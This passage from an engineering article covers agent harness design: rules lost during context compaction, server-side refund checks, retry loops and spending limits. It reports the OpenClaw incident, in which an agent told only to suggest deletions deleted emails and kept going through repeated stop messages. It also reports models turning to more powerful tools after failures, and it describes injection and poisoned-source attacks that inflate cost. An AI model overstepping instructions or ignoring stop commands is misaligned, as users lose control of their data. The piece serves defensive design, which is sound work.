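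Chen also used a language model to judge whether each of 405 shortened contexts, from five of the models, still contained the rule. Agents never broke the rule in the 90 contexts that still contained it, but broke it in 38 percent of the 315 that didn't. Some of these contexts included hostile text, which can make a summary more likely to leave out a rule.

This split alone doesn't prove that losing the rule caused the violations, because a summary that omits the rule might be worse in other ways. A smaller test with GLM-5.1 gives stronger evidence. The model broke no rules with the full history, but with a summary that omitted the rule, it broke that rule 60 percent of the time. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, violations returned to zero.

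Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table shows how often the agent broke the rule, in percent, with 15 episodes for each combination:

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM broke few rules with its own summaries but more than half with summaries from DeepSeek or Claude. Chen concludes that the summariser, not the agent, causes the failure. That goes a little too far, because DeepSeek broke the rule almost three times as often as Claude when both worked from DeepSeek's summaries. Even so, following Microsoft's recommendation to use a smaller, cheaper model for writing summaries could undo the benefit of a more careful agent model.

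Compaction raised violations by an average of 50 percentage points for the organisation's own rules and 6 points for the safety norms. On the $100 spending limit, the task closest to the refund rule, the increase was 43 points. A model may refuse to disclose a social security number because of its training, but its training doesn't include this shop's rule requiring approval above $100.

Where the agent received the rule mattered just as much. Chen repeated the five organisational tasks on three models. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule came from a user's message, 45 points when it came from a memory entry and 33 points when it came from a tool result. Violations didn't rise when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved.

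The overall figure of 30 percent also depends on Chen's tight word limit for summaries. When the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88 to 23 percent, and violations rose from 7 to 28 percent. A harness that allows longer summaries should lose fewer rules at each compaction, but losses can build up over a long session. In another test, violations reached 78 percent after four compactions.

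### Pinning rules so they survive

Chen's remedy is constraint pinning. The harness copies each rule into a separate store that compaction doesn't change. After every compaction, the harness puts the exact wording back into the context and checks that the rule is there. In the main experiment, this reduced violations to zero for all seven models.

A pinned rule averaged about 47 tokens, less than 0.5 percent of a 10,000-token history. Pinning didn't make the agents too cautious. They completed 99 percent of permitted actions, such as purchases below the limit, compared with 90 percent when the rule was in the conversation but not pinned.

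The harness first has to identify which sentences are rules. Wang and colleagues used a small model that reads only the user's messages and lists any instructions, and the harness then attaches this list to the summary. More than 90 percent of the instructions survived, but the small model missed some. Pinning also works only for rules that someone has stated. If an employee has rejected three similar refunds without giving a reason, the harness has no sentence to pin.

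A false message can also override a pinned rule. When Chen added a recent message falsely presented as a policy update from the operator, violations rose from zero to 17 percent. Labelling the pinned rule as one that conversation can't override lowered the rate to 10 percent. As with prompt injection, the model can't reliably tell which text has authority. Chen concludes that real policy changes need a separate, trusted channel.

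Even without a false message, a pinned rule is only text, and the model may not follow it. The Mistral results showed that rules can lose influence while they are still in the context, and Wang's agent deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions even when it had just received a reminder.

### Why task scores can hide the loss

In October 2026, Salle and colleagues tested whether the information lost in compaction makes agents do worse at their tasks. Using the coding harness OpenCode, their agents reproduced the results of machine-learning papers, rebuilt existing programs from scratch and trained small language models. The researchers varied the compaction trigger from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, so that some runs compacted once or not at all and others more than 15 times.

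Task scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored about 0.60 on the research papers with higher triggers but only 0.38 with the lowest trigger. None of the alternative methods reliably beat an ordinary summary.

But the summaries omitted some of the agent's rules. In the program-rebuilding task, the agent's instructions prohibited copying the original program and using the internet, and required an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of these three rules and the tenth left out 1.93, even though the summarising prompt included a specific instruction to provide constraints that should persist.

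GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51. The GPT models also compacted more often, so they probably account for more of the later summaries. Some of the increase over time may come from this mix of models.

Both findings can be true because the scores depend mainly on files. After compaction, an agent can open the program it has been writing, run the tests and work out what is left to do. It can't recover the ban on internet use from the files, because the ban was only in the conversation. The tests check whether the finished program works, so the score can stay high even if the agent has lost the rule.

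Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern in real coding sessions. Summaries preserved 81 percent of the 269 instructions they examined from 44 sessions. The summaries lost 6.2 percent of feature requirements, such as adding a button, but about six times that share of instructions about how to work (35.9 percent) and limits on what the agent could change (36.8 percent). Unlike an added button, an instruction to pause for review may leave no trace in the code.

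This 81 percent is much higher than the 17 percent Wang and colleagues found. The real sessions used different models and a different harness, and their instructions were part of the work in progress. Neither figure is a general survival rate for agents.

The flat task scores also come from small samples. Salle and colleagues used three research papers, two programs for the scores and a third for the count of lost rules. They ran each task twice in each setting, and the scores exclude runs without a valid result. For the models with million-token windows, even the highest trigger was well below half the window. A modest effect could have gone unnoticed, especially in the model-training task, where results varied widely.

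The study doesn't show that losing the rules made agents cheat, because the agents that cheated began before the first compaction. The evidence that a lost rule can change what an agent does comes from Chen's simulations, and Salle and colleagues show that newer models lose rules during realistic work.

### Where to keep the $100 rule

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, treats instructions differently depending on where they come from. According to Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, compaction leaves the system prompt unchanged, and the harness reloads the project's main instruction file from disk. Rules tied to particular files disappear until the agent reads a matching file again. Hooks, which are code that runs at set points, aren't part of the context, so compaction can't remove them.

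For the refund agent, the options are:

| Where the rule is | After compaction | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | It survives only if the summary includes it | The agent refunds $140 without approval |
| System prompt | It stays | The model may not follow it |
| File that the harness reloads | It comes back in full | Someone, or the agent itself, may edit the file |
| Code in the refund tool's server | It still applies | The code may have a bug, or a request may bypass the server |

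The $100 rule belongs in code because a program can check it exactly. The server needs the amount and a record of the employee's approval, and it can get both without relying on the model's summary:

```python
def issue_refund(args, session):
    order = orders.get(args["order_id"], session.customer_id)
    amount = Decimal(str(args["amount"]))
    total = order.refunded_so_far + amount

    if amount <= 0 or total > order.amount_paid:
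        raise ToolError("invalid refund amount")
    if total > 100 and not approvals.cover(order.id, total):
        raise ToolError("refunds above $100 need an employee's approval")
    return payments.refund(order.id, amount)
```

The code checks the total refunded on the order, because otherwise the agent could pay $140 as two refunds of $70. The approval record has to come from a system that the agent can't write to. If the agent could pass `approved=true` itself, a summary that wrongly described the refund as approved would be enough to release the money.

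The check also has to run before the payment. Anthropic notes that a Claude Code hook that runs after a tool call can report an error but can't block the call.

The developer should still put the rule in the system prompt. Otherwise, after compaction, the agent might promise the customer $140 and find out about the approval requirement only when the server refuses. With the rule in its instructions, it can ask an employee first and tell the customer to expect a short wait.

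A program can't easily check whether the agent has apologised sincerely or explained a refusal clearly, so rules that require this fit better in the system prompt than in code. A long returns policy could go in a file that the harness reloads, as long as the agent has no permission to change it.

Rules that people make up during a session are harder to preserve, because the developer couldn't have put them in the system prompt. An employee might write, "Don't refund this customer until the warehouse has checked the serial number," and a summary could easily drop it. The harness could pin the sentence so that it stays in the context, but a refund hold on the order would be safer. If the employee can set the hold with a button, and only the warehouse can clear it, the server can refuse the payment even if the model no longer has the message.

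## How retries turn into loops that do not stop

The server behind `issue_refund` now refuses some payments, such as a $140 refund that no employee has approved. But the refund agent's harness retries a failed call until it succeeds. It would keep resending the $140 refund request and getting the same error for as long as the program ran.

### Faults that retrying can cure

Retrying can fix a temporary fault. If a connection drops or the payment service is briefly overloaded, the same request may go through a few seconds later. A permanent fault, such as an order number that doesn't exist or a refund larger than the price the customer paid, will make every retry fail until somebody changes the request or the system.

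Web services usually return a status code with an error, and a harness can use it to decide whether to retry. Code 429 means that the client has sent too many requests, and 503 means that the service is unavailable, so it makes sense to try again later. Code 400 means that the request was malformed, and 403 means that it was forbidden, so the same request will normally fail again. The codes aren't always reliable, though. Some services return 500, a general server error, for almost any problem, and a timeout comes with no code.

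### How many attempts to expect

Let *p* be the probability that an attempt fails, and assume for now that it is the same every time. The first attempt always happens, the second happens with probability *p*, the third with probability *p*², and so on. If nothing limits the retries, the expected number of attempts is

1 + *p* + *p*² + … = 1/(1 − *p*).

If the harness gives up after *m* attempts, the sum stops at the *m*-th term:

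1 + *p* + … + *p*<sup>m−1</sup> = (1 − *p*<sup>m</sup>)/(1 − *p*).

The probability that all *m* attempts fail is *p*<sup>m</sup>. With a cap of three, the formulas give these values:

| Chance that an attempt fails | Expected attempts, no cap | Expected attempts, cap of 3 | Chance that all 3 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.11 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 2 | 1.75 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 10 | 2.71 | 72.9% |
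| 99% | 100 | 2.97 | 97.0% |
| 100% | No end | 3 | 100% |

In the top row, the cap has almost no downside, because three attempts raise the success rate from 90 to 99.9 percent. As *p* approaches 1, the average number of attempts without a cap grows without limit, and at *p* = 1 the uncapped loop never ends.

In practice *p* differs between calls, and each failure is evidence about which kind of fault has occurred. Suppose 5 percent of calls have a permanent fault and the others fail 10 percent of the time. After *k* failures in a row, the probability that the fault is permanent is

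0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1<sup>k</sup>).

This comes to 34 percent after one failure, 84 percent after two and 98 percent after three. A fourth attempt would have less than a 2 percent chance of success.

Retry caps can multiply when several parts of a system each retry. The payment company's software library might try a request three times before it reports an error. The harness might call the refund tool three times, and a job queue might rerun the whole case three times if it fails. Together they make up to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 attempts. The extra layers make little difference when a fault is temporary, because the first success stops the retries at every layer, but a permanent fault leads to all 27 attempts. Developers can avoid this by letting only one layer retry and having the others pass the error on.

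### What is different about an agent

In an ordinary program, a retry happens where a programmer wrote one. An agent can also retry because the model reads an error and writes another tool call. This retry isn't written in the code, so there may be no counter to limit it. If the model calls the refund tool three times and each call goes through the three layers above, the number of attempts rises to 81. Each new tool call also requires another model call, which usually costs far more than resending a web request.

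The model may also change the failing call slightly. Suppose a customer swaps two digits of an order number:

```text
get_order("20417763")        no such order for this customer
get_order("#20417763")       order_id must be eight digits
get_order("order 20417763")  order_id must be eight digits
```

A harness that counts identical calls would count each of these three calls once. All three fail because the number is wrong, and only the customer can supply the correct number.

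Rewording a failed request sometimes works. If a tool rejects a date because it expects the year first, the model can correct the format, whereas an ordinary program would repeat the mistake. This ability is part of the reason to use an agent, so banning second attempts would be too strict. But the error message has to identify the problem. An error that reads only "request failed" could mean a wrong amount, a missing approval or a dropped connection, so the model's next attempt is a guess. The ToolPrivBench experiments showed that some models also turn to more powerful tools after repeated failures.

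The refund server could return an error like this instead:

```json
{
  "error": "approval_required",
  "message": "Refunds above $100 need an employee's approval.",
  "retryable": false
}
```

The model can act on the message. The harness can use the last field to block further attempts at this refund until an approval exists, whatever the model outputs. Developers still have to keep private facts out of detailed errors. For instance, `get_order` returns "no such order for this customer" whether the order doesn't exist or belongs to someone else.

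### What keeps a loop going

Hou and colleagues classify loops by what controls whether they continue, because an exit in the code is of little use if nothing guarantees that the agent will reach it. Four of these controls could appear in the refund agent:

| What keeps the loop going | Example | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | The harness continues while each reply contains a tool call | The model writes a reply without one |
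| Tool result | The agent checks a refund's status until it reads "settled" | The bank settles the payment |
| Exception (an error that interrupts the program) | The harness catches a payment error and sends the request again | The payment service accepts the request |
| Another agent | A reviewing agent returns each draft for changes | The reviewer accepts a draft |

Hou and colleagues found unbounded loops in public code that came from retries, tool calls and conversations between agents. A single loop can also combine several of these. For example, if a reviewing agent rejects a draft because a refund hasn't settled, the writing agent may check the status, revise the draft and submit it again, even though neither agent can speed up the refund.

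The right fix depends on the type of loop. A clearer error message may help a model that keeps correcting the wrong thing, but it has no effect on a harness that catches every exception and starts again without input from the model.

### Paying the same refund twice

A retry can do harm even when it ends quickly. Suppose the payment service sends the customer $40 for the kettle, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The harness gets a timeout, just as it would if the payment had failed, and sends the refund again.

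If 10 percent of confirmations get lost and the agent retries until it receives one, the shop pays each refund an average of 1/(1 − 0.1) ≈ 1.11 times. On 100 refunds of $40 each, it pays out about $4,444 when it owes $4,000.

A cap on attempts hardly reduces duplicate payments. With a limit of three, 100 refunds lead to 111.0 payments instead of 111.1, because most duplicates come from the first retry.

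The server's check on the total refunded may not catch the duplicates either. If the shop updates that total only when a confirmation arrives, it will still be zero at the second attempt. Even with an up-to-date total, the check would let a $15 partial refund on the $40 kettle go through twice.

The payment needs to be idempotent, which means that it has the same effect whether the service receives the request once or several times. Looking up an order already has this property. For a payment, the usual method is an idempotency key, a unique identifier that stays the same across retries:

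1. Before the first attempt, the shop's server creates a record for the refund, with an identifier such as `refund-7731`.
2. The server sends that identifier to the payment service along with the request.
3. The payment service saves the key, pays the $40 and saves the result next to the key.
4. The confirmation gets lost, so the server sends the same request with the same key.
5. The payment service finds the key, makes no new payment and returns the saved result.

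With keys, 100 refunds still take about 111 requests, but they lead to only 100 payments.

The shop's server should create the key, since the model might write a new one each time it rewords the call. If the server derived the key from the order number and amount, a customer with two valid $15 claims on one order would receive only one payment, and a change from $40 to $39.99 would count as a new refund. Tying the key to the customer's claim avoids both problems.

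The payment service also has to check for the key and save it in one indivisible operation. Otherwise, if two requests arrive together, the service could find no key for either and pay the refund twice. Services may delete old keys, so before a late retry the server should check whether the refund has already gone through. `send_email` needs similar protection, although sending the same apology three times does less harm than paying a refund three times.

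An idempotency key can prevent a repeated request from causing a second payment, but it doesn't end the loop. The agent could still send the same request all night, and the shop would pay for the model calls.

### When a limit covers only part of the loop

To be effective, a bound must cover the whole repeated path as well as hold whatever the model outputs. The code below contains a limit that falls short of this. One agent writes a reply to the customer and a second model reviews it:

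```python
while True:
    reply = run_agent(case, max_turns=10)
    verdict = review(reply)
    if verdict.accepted:
        break
    case.add_feedback(verdict.comments)
```

The setting `max_turns=10` stops each run of the writing agent after ten model calls, but the `while` loop then starts a new run and the count resets. The `break` can end the loop, depending on what the reviewer outputs. If the reviewer keeps rejecting drafts because they lack a promise that the shop's rules forbid, the loop could run forever. Hou and colleagues point out that a turn cap on an inner agent generally doesn't cover an outer loop of this kind.

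The developer can limit the outer loop as well, and share one budget across everything inside it:

```python
def answer(case):
    budget = Budget(model_calls=25, dollars=1.00)
    try:
        for attempt in range(3):
            reply = run_agent(case, max_turns=10, budget=budget)
            verdict = review(reply, budget=budget)
            if verdict.accepted:
                return reply
            case.add_feedback(verdict.comments)
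    except BudgetExceeded:
        pass
    return hand_to_employee(case)
```

Without the budget, three passes of up to eleven model calls each could make 33 calls. The budget caps the total at 25 and also limits the cost, provided both functions check it before every model call.

Agents that start other agents especially need a shared budget. If an agent starts one helper in each of its ten turns, and each helper also has ten turns, the helpers can make 100 model calls. Another level of helpers could make 1,000, even though no agent exceeds its own limit.

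A limit that covers the right loop can still fail. A developer may turn it off while debugging and forget to turn it back on. If the program keeps its count in memory, the count resets when a job queue restarts a crashed run. An error handler might also catch the "limit reached" error and start the agent again.

### The accounting agent that spent $50,000

Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) presents a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultancy Mandiant, as an example of harm without an attacker. An accounting agent entered a runaway loop and made more than 15,000 high-cost API calls (requests to other software services) in less than an hour. The calls generated about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted active business transactions.

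Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, gives a more detailed, second-hand account on the blog of a company that runs its own agents. A global financial-services company had assigned the agent to reconcile anomalies in a ledger, with permission to read and write in its billing databases. The agent came across a corrupted null value (a marker for missing data), and the tool it called to format the record failed. The agent then kept trying to correct the problem.

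If that account is right, the fault was permanent: the formatting tool would have failed on the same record every time, so *p* was 1 or close to it. The agent averaged more than four calls a second, at about $3.30 per call. A single agent that waits for each model reply before continuing would rarely reach that rate, which suggests that many calls ran at once or that each step triggered several.

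Churchill argues that the company needed a spending limit checked before each paid action, because a spending dashboard would have shown the loss too late. A $100 budget would have stopped the agent after about 30 calls, but it might not have protected the business transactions, because an agent with write access can change a live record in its first few calls.

### Loops in which every call succeeds

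An agent can also keep running indefinitely without any errors. SC Media reports that the security company Forcepoint demonstrated this in August 2026 with a simulated research assistant. The assistant had instructions to investigate related topics. A poisoned source returned a long list of further topics for every lookup, and the assistant investigated those too.

Without a call budget or a limit on search depth, the assistant made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10. A second version, which had both limits and a rule that stopped the run when the number of tasks grew too quickly, made one call at a cost of $0.02.

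Forcepoint, which sells security products, set the price of $0.02 per call and the maximum of 500 calls for the demonstration, so the five-hundredfold gap between the two versions is weak evidence about real bills. The lookups were simulated, and Forcepoint had not seen this attack in the real world. The test shows that the mechanism works, but a version that stops after one call might be too strict for legitimate research, which often takes many lookups.

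Without the cap, the calls could grow much faster than in an ordinary retry loop. If each result lists five new topics and the agent follows them all, it makes 1 call at the first level, then 5, 25, 125 and 625, for a total of 781 after five levels. A depth limit of three would hold the total to 31.

Tech Times' *AI Agents Can Be Tricked Into Burning Cash* (2026) describes a study, *Beyond Max Tokens*, in which attackers induced long chains of tool calls that raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times. The agent still completed its task, so a developer watching only for failed tasks would have missed the attack. The chains also got past filters on prompts and outputs.

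OWASP includes Forcepoint's scenario under "unbounded consumption", its category for applications that lack proper controls on resource use. The category also covers attackers who copy a model by sending it huge numbers of queries. In its account of the category, Forcepoint also includes using stolen keys to run up somebody else's bill, and prompts that make a reasoning model think at great length about a simple question.

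Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) attributes the category's four-place rise to practitioners giving more weight to resource and cost exhaustion. The new ranking therefore reflects growing concern more than a measured rise in incidents.

### Comparing the ways to stop

Developers can choose among several mechanisms, and each leaves a gap:

| Mechanism | Useful against | What it misses | What it may wrongly stop or delay |
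|---|---|---|---|
| Step cap | A model that keeps requesting tools | One step that sets off hundreds of calls | A long task that is going well |
| Time limit | A call that hangs | A fast, expensive loop | A task that is waiting for a slow service |
| Spending budget | Costly loops of any type | Cheap calls that do harm, such as duplicate refunds | An expensive task that is worth the money |
| Backoff | Overloading a service that is struggling | A permanent fault, which it only slows down | A customer who needs a quick answer |
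| Circuit breaker | A service that is down | Loops in which every call succeeds | Valid requests from other customers |
| No-progress detection | Repeated calls or errors | Reworded calls and results that keep changing | Legitimate checks on a slow payment |

Most agent frameworks, which are ready-made software for building harnesses, offer a step cap. In 2025 releases, the default was 10 turns in the OpenAI Agents SDK, 15 iterations in LangChain's AgentExecutor and 25 steps in LangGraph. A team of agents in Microsoft's AutoGen had no limit unless the developer set one. These defaults can change between versions, so setting the value explicitly is safer.

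The numbers aren't directly comparable because a turn in the OpenAI kit is one model call together with any tools it triggers, while LangGraph normally counts a model call and the tool run that follows as two steps. According to Hou and colleagues, the OpenAI kit raises an error when it reaches the limit, and the developer has to decide what happens next. LangChain warns that disabling its limit may cause an infinite loop.

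A low cap on tool calls works for refunds but not for software development, where one request may need hundreds of calls. Raising the cap to 1,000 for such work leaves little protection against a loop that costs $3.30 per call.

A time limit doesn't cap spending, so a one-hour limit would not have stopped the accounting agent, which spent $50,000 in less than an hour. The harness also has to be able to interrupt a call in progress, because checking the limit only between steps won't end a call that hangs.

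A spending budget limits cost directly, but the harness can calculate the exact price of a call only after it finishes. If 100 calls at $3.30 are running when the budget runs out, the company can overspend by $330. The harness can prevent this by reserving the highest possible price before each call and returning the unused amount to the budget afterwards.

Backoff means waiting longer after each failure, for example 1 second, then 2, 4 and 8. Ignoring the time the calls themselves take, an agent that kept doubling its wait would make only 12 attempts in the first hour. Many programs cap the wait, however. With a 60-second cap, the agent would make 65 attempts in the first hour and 60 in every hour after that. Developers usually add a small random delay so that hundreds of agents don't all return to a recovering service at the same moment. Backoff works only if the harness counts failures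 across calls. Otherwise, the wait may restart at 1 second when the model writes a new call.

In traditional software engineering, a circuit breaker blocks all calls to a service for a while after a set number of failures, then lets one through as a test. It can protect a payment service from many agents at once, which a cap on each run can't do. But if it counts invalid requests as failures, one customer's mistyped order number could block refunds for everyone. Writers on agents often use the term more loosely. SC Media, for example, uses it for Forcepoint's controls, which stop a single run when it exceeds a limit on steps, depth or cost.

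No-progress detection is meant to recognise the loop itself. The simplest version stops the agent after several identical calls, but it would miss calls that reword the order number. It works better to compare outcomes, for example by stopping the agent if five steps pass without a new fact about the order or a change in its refund status. That rule would still miss the poisoned source, which supplies a new fact every time, and it would wrongly stop an agent that checks once an hour whether a bank transfer has arrived.

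### Setting limits for the refund agent

Companies appear to use these controls less than they need them. Cognizant's *The fastest way to scale AI agents* (2026) reports a survey of people who manage cloud spending at large companies in the US, UK and India. Of the respondents, 97 percent said that an agent session had exceeded its expected cost or activity, and 36 percent had runaway sessions that materially affected their budget or operations. Only 32 percent had breakers for loops and retries. Cognizant is a consultancy that sells AI services, and the 97 percent could include sessions that cost only a few cents more than expected. The 36 percent figure is more informative, though it depends on what respondents considered material.

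A kettle refund takes three or four model calls, and a 20-step run costs about $0.36 with full caching. The shop could therefore start with these limits:

- 20 model calls and $1 for each case, shared by every agent and retry involved
- five minutes of working time, not counting the time spent waiting for the customer
- three attempts for a temporary fault, with backoff, and one for an error marked as not retryable
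- one payment for each refund claim, enforced with an idempotency key
- a stop after the same error code three times, however the model has worded the calls

The shop should adjust these numbers using records of cases that ended well. If 1 percent of valid cases need more than 20 calls and the shop handles 1,000 cases a day, a cap of 20 will give its staff ten extra cases daily. They may accept that or prefer a cap of 30.

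Limits on each case don't restrict the number of cases. At $1 per conversation, someone who opens 10,000 support conversations could still cost the shop $10,000. TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high* reports Forcepoint's advice to also set budgets for each API key, user and team. Someone has to monitor these budgets, but Forcepoint's researcher Jyotika Singh notes that security teams rarely look at cloud bills and finance teams rarely review how an agent works.

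When the refund agent reaches a limit, the harness should save a record of the agent's actions, including any unconfirmed payment, and pass the case to an employee. An employee who sees only "agent stopped" might issue the refund by hand and pay the customer twice. The record should include the claim's idempotency key so the employee can check whether the money has already been sent.

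## How the three faults make one another worse

Broad tools, shortened histories and loops without limits can all occur in the same run, and each can make the others more harmful. In February 2026 a user of the agent OpenClaw reported an incident that seems to have involved all three.

### The OpenClaw inbox incident

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer. According to Krebs on Security (2026), it is most useful with complete access to the user's digital life, including email and calendar. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had used it for weeks on a small test inbox. She then gave it her real inbox and told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to".

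The agent started deleting emails. Willison (2026) describes a screenshot in which Yue asks it at 6:00 pm what it is doing, then writes "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands to find and trash old messages, and one command included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and ended the processes.

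Accounts of the damage differ. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while *Incident 1542* (AI Incident Database, 2026) reports only that it tried to delete emails. The agent wrote that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails. Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so Yue may have been able to restore them.

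### What the record shows about the cause

Yue says her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost her instruction. The weeks of success on a small inbox fit this explanation. However, the screenshots show the conversation and the commands but not the summary, so they can't confirm it.

According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered being told not to act without approval, and it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This seems to contradict her account, but her question repeated the instruction, so the model could have written that answer even if the summary had dropped it.

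A remaining "be proactive" instruction may also have led the agent to act, even if Yue's rule was still in the context. She had deleted every such instruction she could find in the agent's files, but Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying "Maybe I missed something".

Wang and colleagues modelled their inbox experiment, in which an agent deleted emails only after compaction, on this incident. In one session, the summary changed a request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten. The 100 sessions combined 20 random seeds with five ways of telling the agent to continue, so there may have been only 20 different summaries. The experiment makes Yue's explanation credible but doesn't show that this is what happened to her.

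### Why the stop messages failed

OpenClaw had a stop control outside the model. Its harness compared each message with six words: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". It ignored capitalization but required an exact match, so "stop" alone should have ended the run, but "STOP OPENCLAW" did not match.

OpenClaw's developers then added more stop phrases in the code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, including "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything", two of the messages Yue had sent. One of the change's tests still treated "do not do that" as an ordinary message, but the release notes for version 2026.2.24 (OpenClaw, 2026) list it as a stop command.

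The settings determine what happens to a message that doesn't match. In some modes that OpenClaw now documents, the message waits until the current run ends, so it can't stop that run. In another, the model receives the message before its next decision but may not follow it. The screenshots don't show which of these happened to Yue's messages.

The agent's searches and deletions seem to have worked, so it was probably not retrying failed calls, and a limit on retries would not have stopped it.

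### One change at each point

A single design change at any of three points could have limited the harm:

| Point | What the setup allowed | Change | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | The agent could read and delete emails | Give it read-only access | It suggests deleting the wrong emails |
| Compaction | The instruction was only in the chat | Pin the instruction outside the history | The model ignores it |
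| Loop | The run continued until Yue ended the processes | Pause the run whenever the user sends a message | The agent deletes emails before the user notices |

Read-only access would have been the strongest of these safeguards, because it prevents deletions even if the instruction is no longer in the model's context and nobody is watching. The agent could still have suggested deletions, since that doesn't require permission to delete.

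After the incident, the agent wrote Yue's rule into its memory file. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* notes that this file survives compaction, unlike an instruction in the chat. OpenClaw has also since changed compaction so that the harness carries a limited copy of the user's active request through repeated summaries, according to its compaction documentation. Yue's instruction was part of her request, so the change might have preserved it.

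### A failed lookup that ends in an unapproved refund

Yue's agent filled its context with emails, and retries can fill a context too. For example, the original refund agent has no limit on retries, its $100 rule is only in the conversation, and its `issue_refund` tool doesn't check for approval.

Suppose a customer disputes several orders, including the broken $140 coffee machine. After 20 steps, the agent needs only a delivery date, but the table that holds it is locked for maintenance. The model reads the error and tries again, making 40 attempts in all. Each attempt adds the usual 1,500 tokens, and the harness compacts the history when the context reaches 90,000 tokens.

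1. The retries lengthen the context. By the cost formula, 20 steps use 405,000 input tokens and 60 steps use 3,015,000, so 40 retries would add 2,610,000 if the harness never compacted the history.
2. The longer context triggers compaction. The first retry sends 36,000 tokens, and the 37th would send 6,000 + 56 × 1,500 = 90,000. By then, failed attempts make up 54,000 of those tokens, or 60 percent.
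3. The summary drops the $100 rule. It records that the customer wants $140 back, that photos confirm the damage and that the delivery date is missing.
4. The 40th retry succeeds because the maintenance has ended. The agent now has everything the summary lists as necessary, and it still has `issue_refund`. It pays the customer $140 without asking an employee.

Compaction happens too late to save many tokens. With a 2,000-token summary, the retries still add about 2.4 million, including the tokens the model reads to write the summary.

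The run would look normal to someone who checked only its last few steps, which show a successful lookup and a refund equal to the price paid. The bill might not attract attention either, because at $5 per million tokens, the 2,610,000 tokens cost about $13 without caching and $1.58 with full caching.

In ToolPrivBench, some models used stronger tools more often after failures. This agent's database credential can write as well as read, so if the lookup failed and an orders table were still available, the agent might also enter a delivery date there itself and treat the problem as solved.

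### How much the result depends on the design

The chain occurs only if retries stay in the context. If the harness resends the query itself and gives the model only the final result, 40 attempts add no more text than one. If the model makes each attempt itself but each call and its error take up only 300 tokens, compaction doesn't begin until the 181st retry.

A larger context window also delays compaction. OpenClaw's built-in compaction now starts at 750,000 tokens for a model with a million-token window. At 1,500 tokens per attempt, the refund agent would reach that threshold on its 477th retry. The shop would pay for all of those calls, and the model might stop following the rule before any summary removed it.

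Limits on the loop stop the sequence earlier. With a cap of three retries, the fault adds 112,500 input tokens, and the context stays far below 90,000 tokens. A budget of $1 per case would stop the agent after about 20 retries, counting only input tokens and assuming full caching. But neither limit protects the rule when a long, legitimate dispute reaches the compaction threshold without any failures. In that case, the payment server has to check for approval.

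### When a fix for one fault feeds another

If the server check is the only fix added, the agent can retry a refused refund endlessly, and each refusal lengthens the context.

OpenClaw's developers faced a similar trade-off between loops and lost information. If the model that summarizes older context times out, every later turn could wait for the same timeout, making the session unusable. The harness therefore completes some automatic compactions without a new summary. It keeps recent messages, the pending request and any earlier summary, but drops older facts that no summary recorded. The full transcript stays on disk, but later compactions don't bring those facts back into the context.

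### What 255 bug reports show

Developers of real agents have received reports of several steps in this chain. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) studies what it calls agent-reactive bugs, which are failures that occur only when a model produces a particular output and the harness handles it badly.

They collected 32,373 issues that users had filed on GitHub up to April 2026 for two coding agents, Codex and Gemini-CLI, and two frameworks for building agents, LangChain and CrewAI. Filters removed feature requests, bugs that didn't involve a model call and reports with little discussion. Two of the researchers then read the remaining 3,037 issues and identified 255 agent-reactive bugs, or 8.4 percent. They sorted these by what the user observed:

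| Symptom | Reports | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Silent error | 108 | The agent appears to work, but the result is wrong |
| Crash | 71 | The session ends or can't continue |
| Error in the output | 34 | The user receives a raw error message |
| Retry loop | 33 | The agent repeats the same or an equivalent action |
| Hang | 9 | The agent makes no visible progress |

A second classification covers the behaviour that triggered each bug. The most common triggers were ignored instructions (67), unexpected tool arguments (62) and replies in a format the harness couldn't read (49). The others were harness interfaces that couldn't handle a valid action (23), invented statements (20), empty replies (12), context overflow (11) and tools or argument names that didn't exist (11).

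One Gemini-CLI report shows how a loop can fill a context. The agent tried to replace text that didn't exactly match anything in the file. After each error, it read the file again and tried another edit with the same problem, until it reached its iteration limit or the user closed the session. Chen and colleagues note that such loops pollute the context and affect later work.

In a CrewAI report, a user asked for one database record, and the agent retrieved ten thousand with a single broad query. The next request exceeded the context window and crashed the agent. The refund agent could crash the same way if it ran a `run_sql` query that left out the order number.

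A poor summary can make an agent lose track of unfinished work. In one Codex report, the agent had edited several files in a Java project when the harness compacted its history. The summary omitted the edits, so the agent made a new plan as if it had just started, then waited for the user. An agent that didn't wait could have repeated the work and filled its context again.

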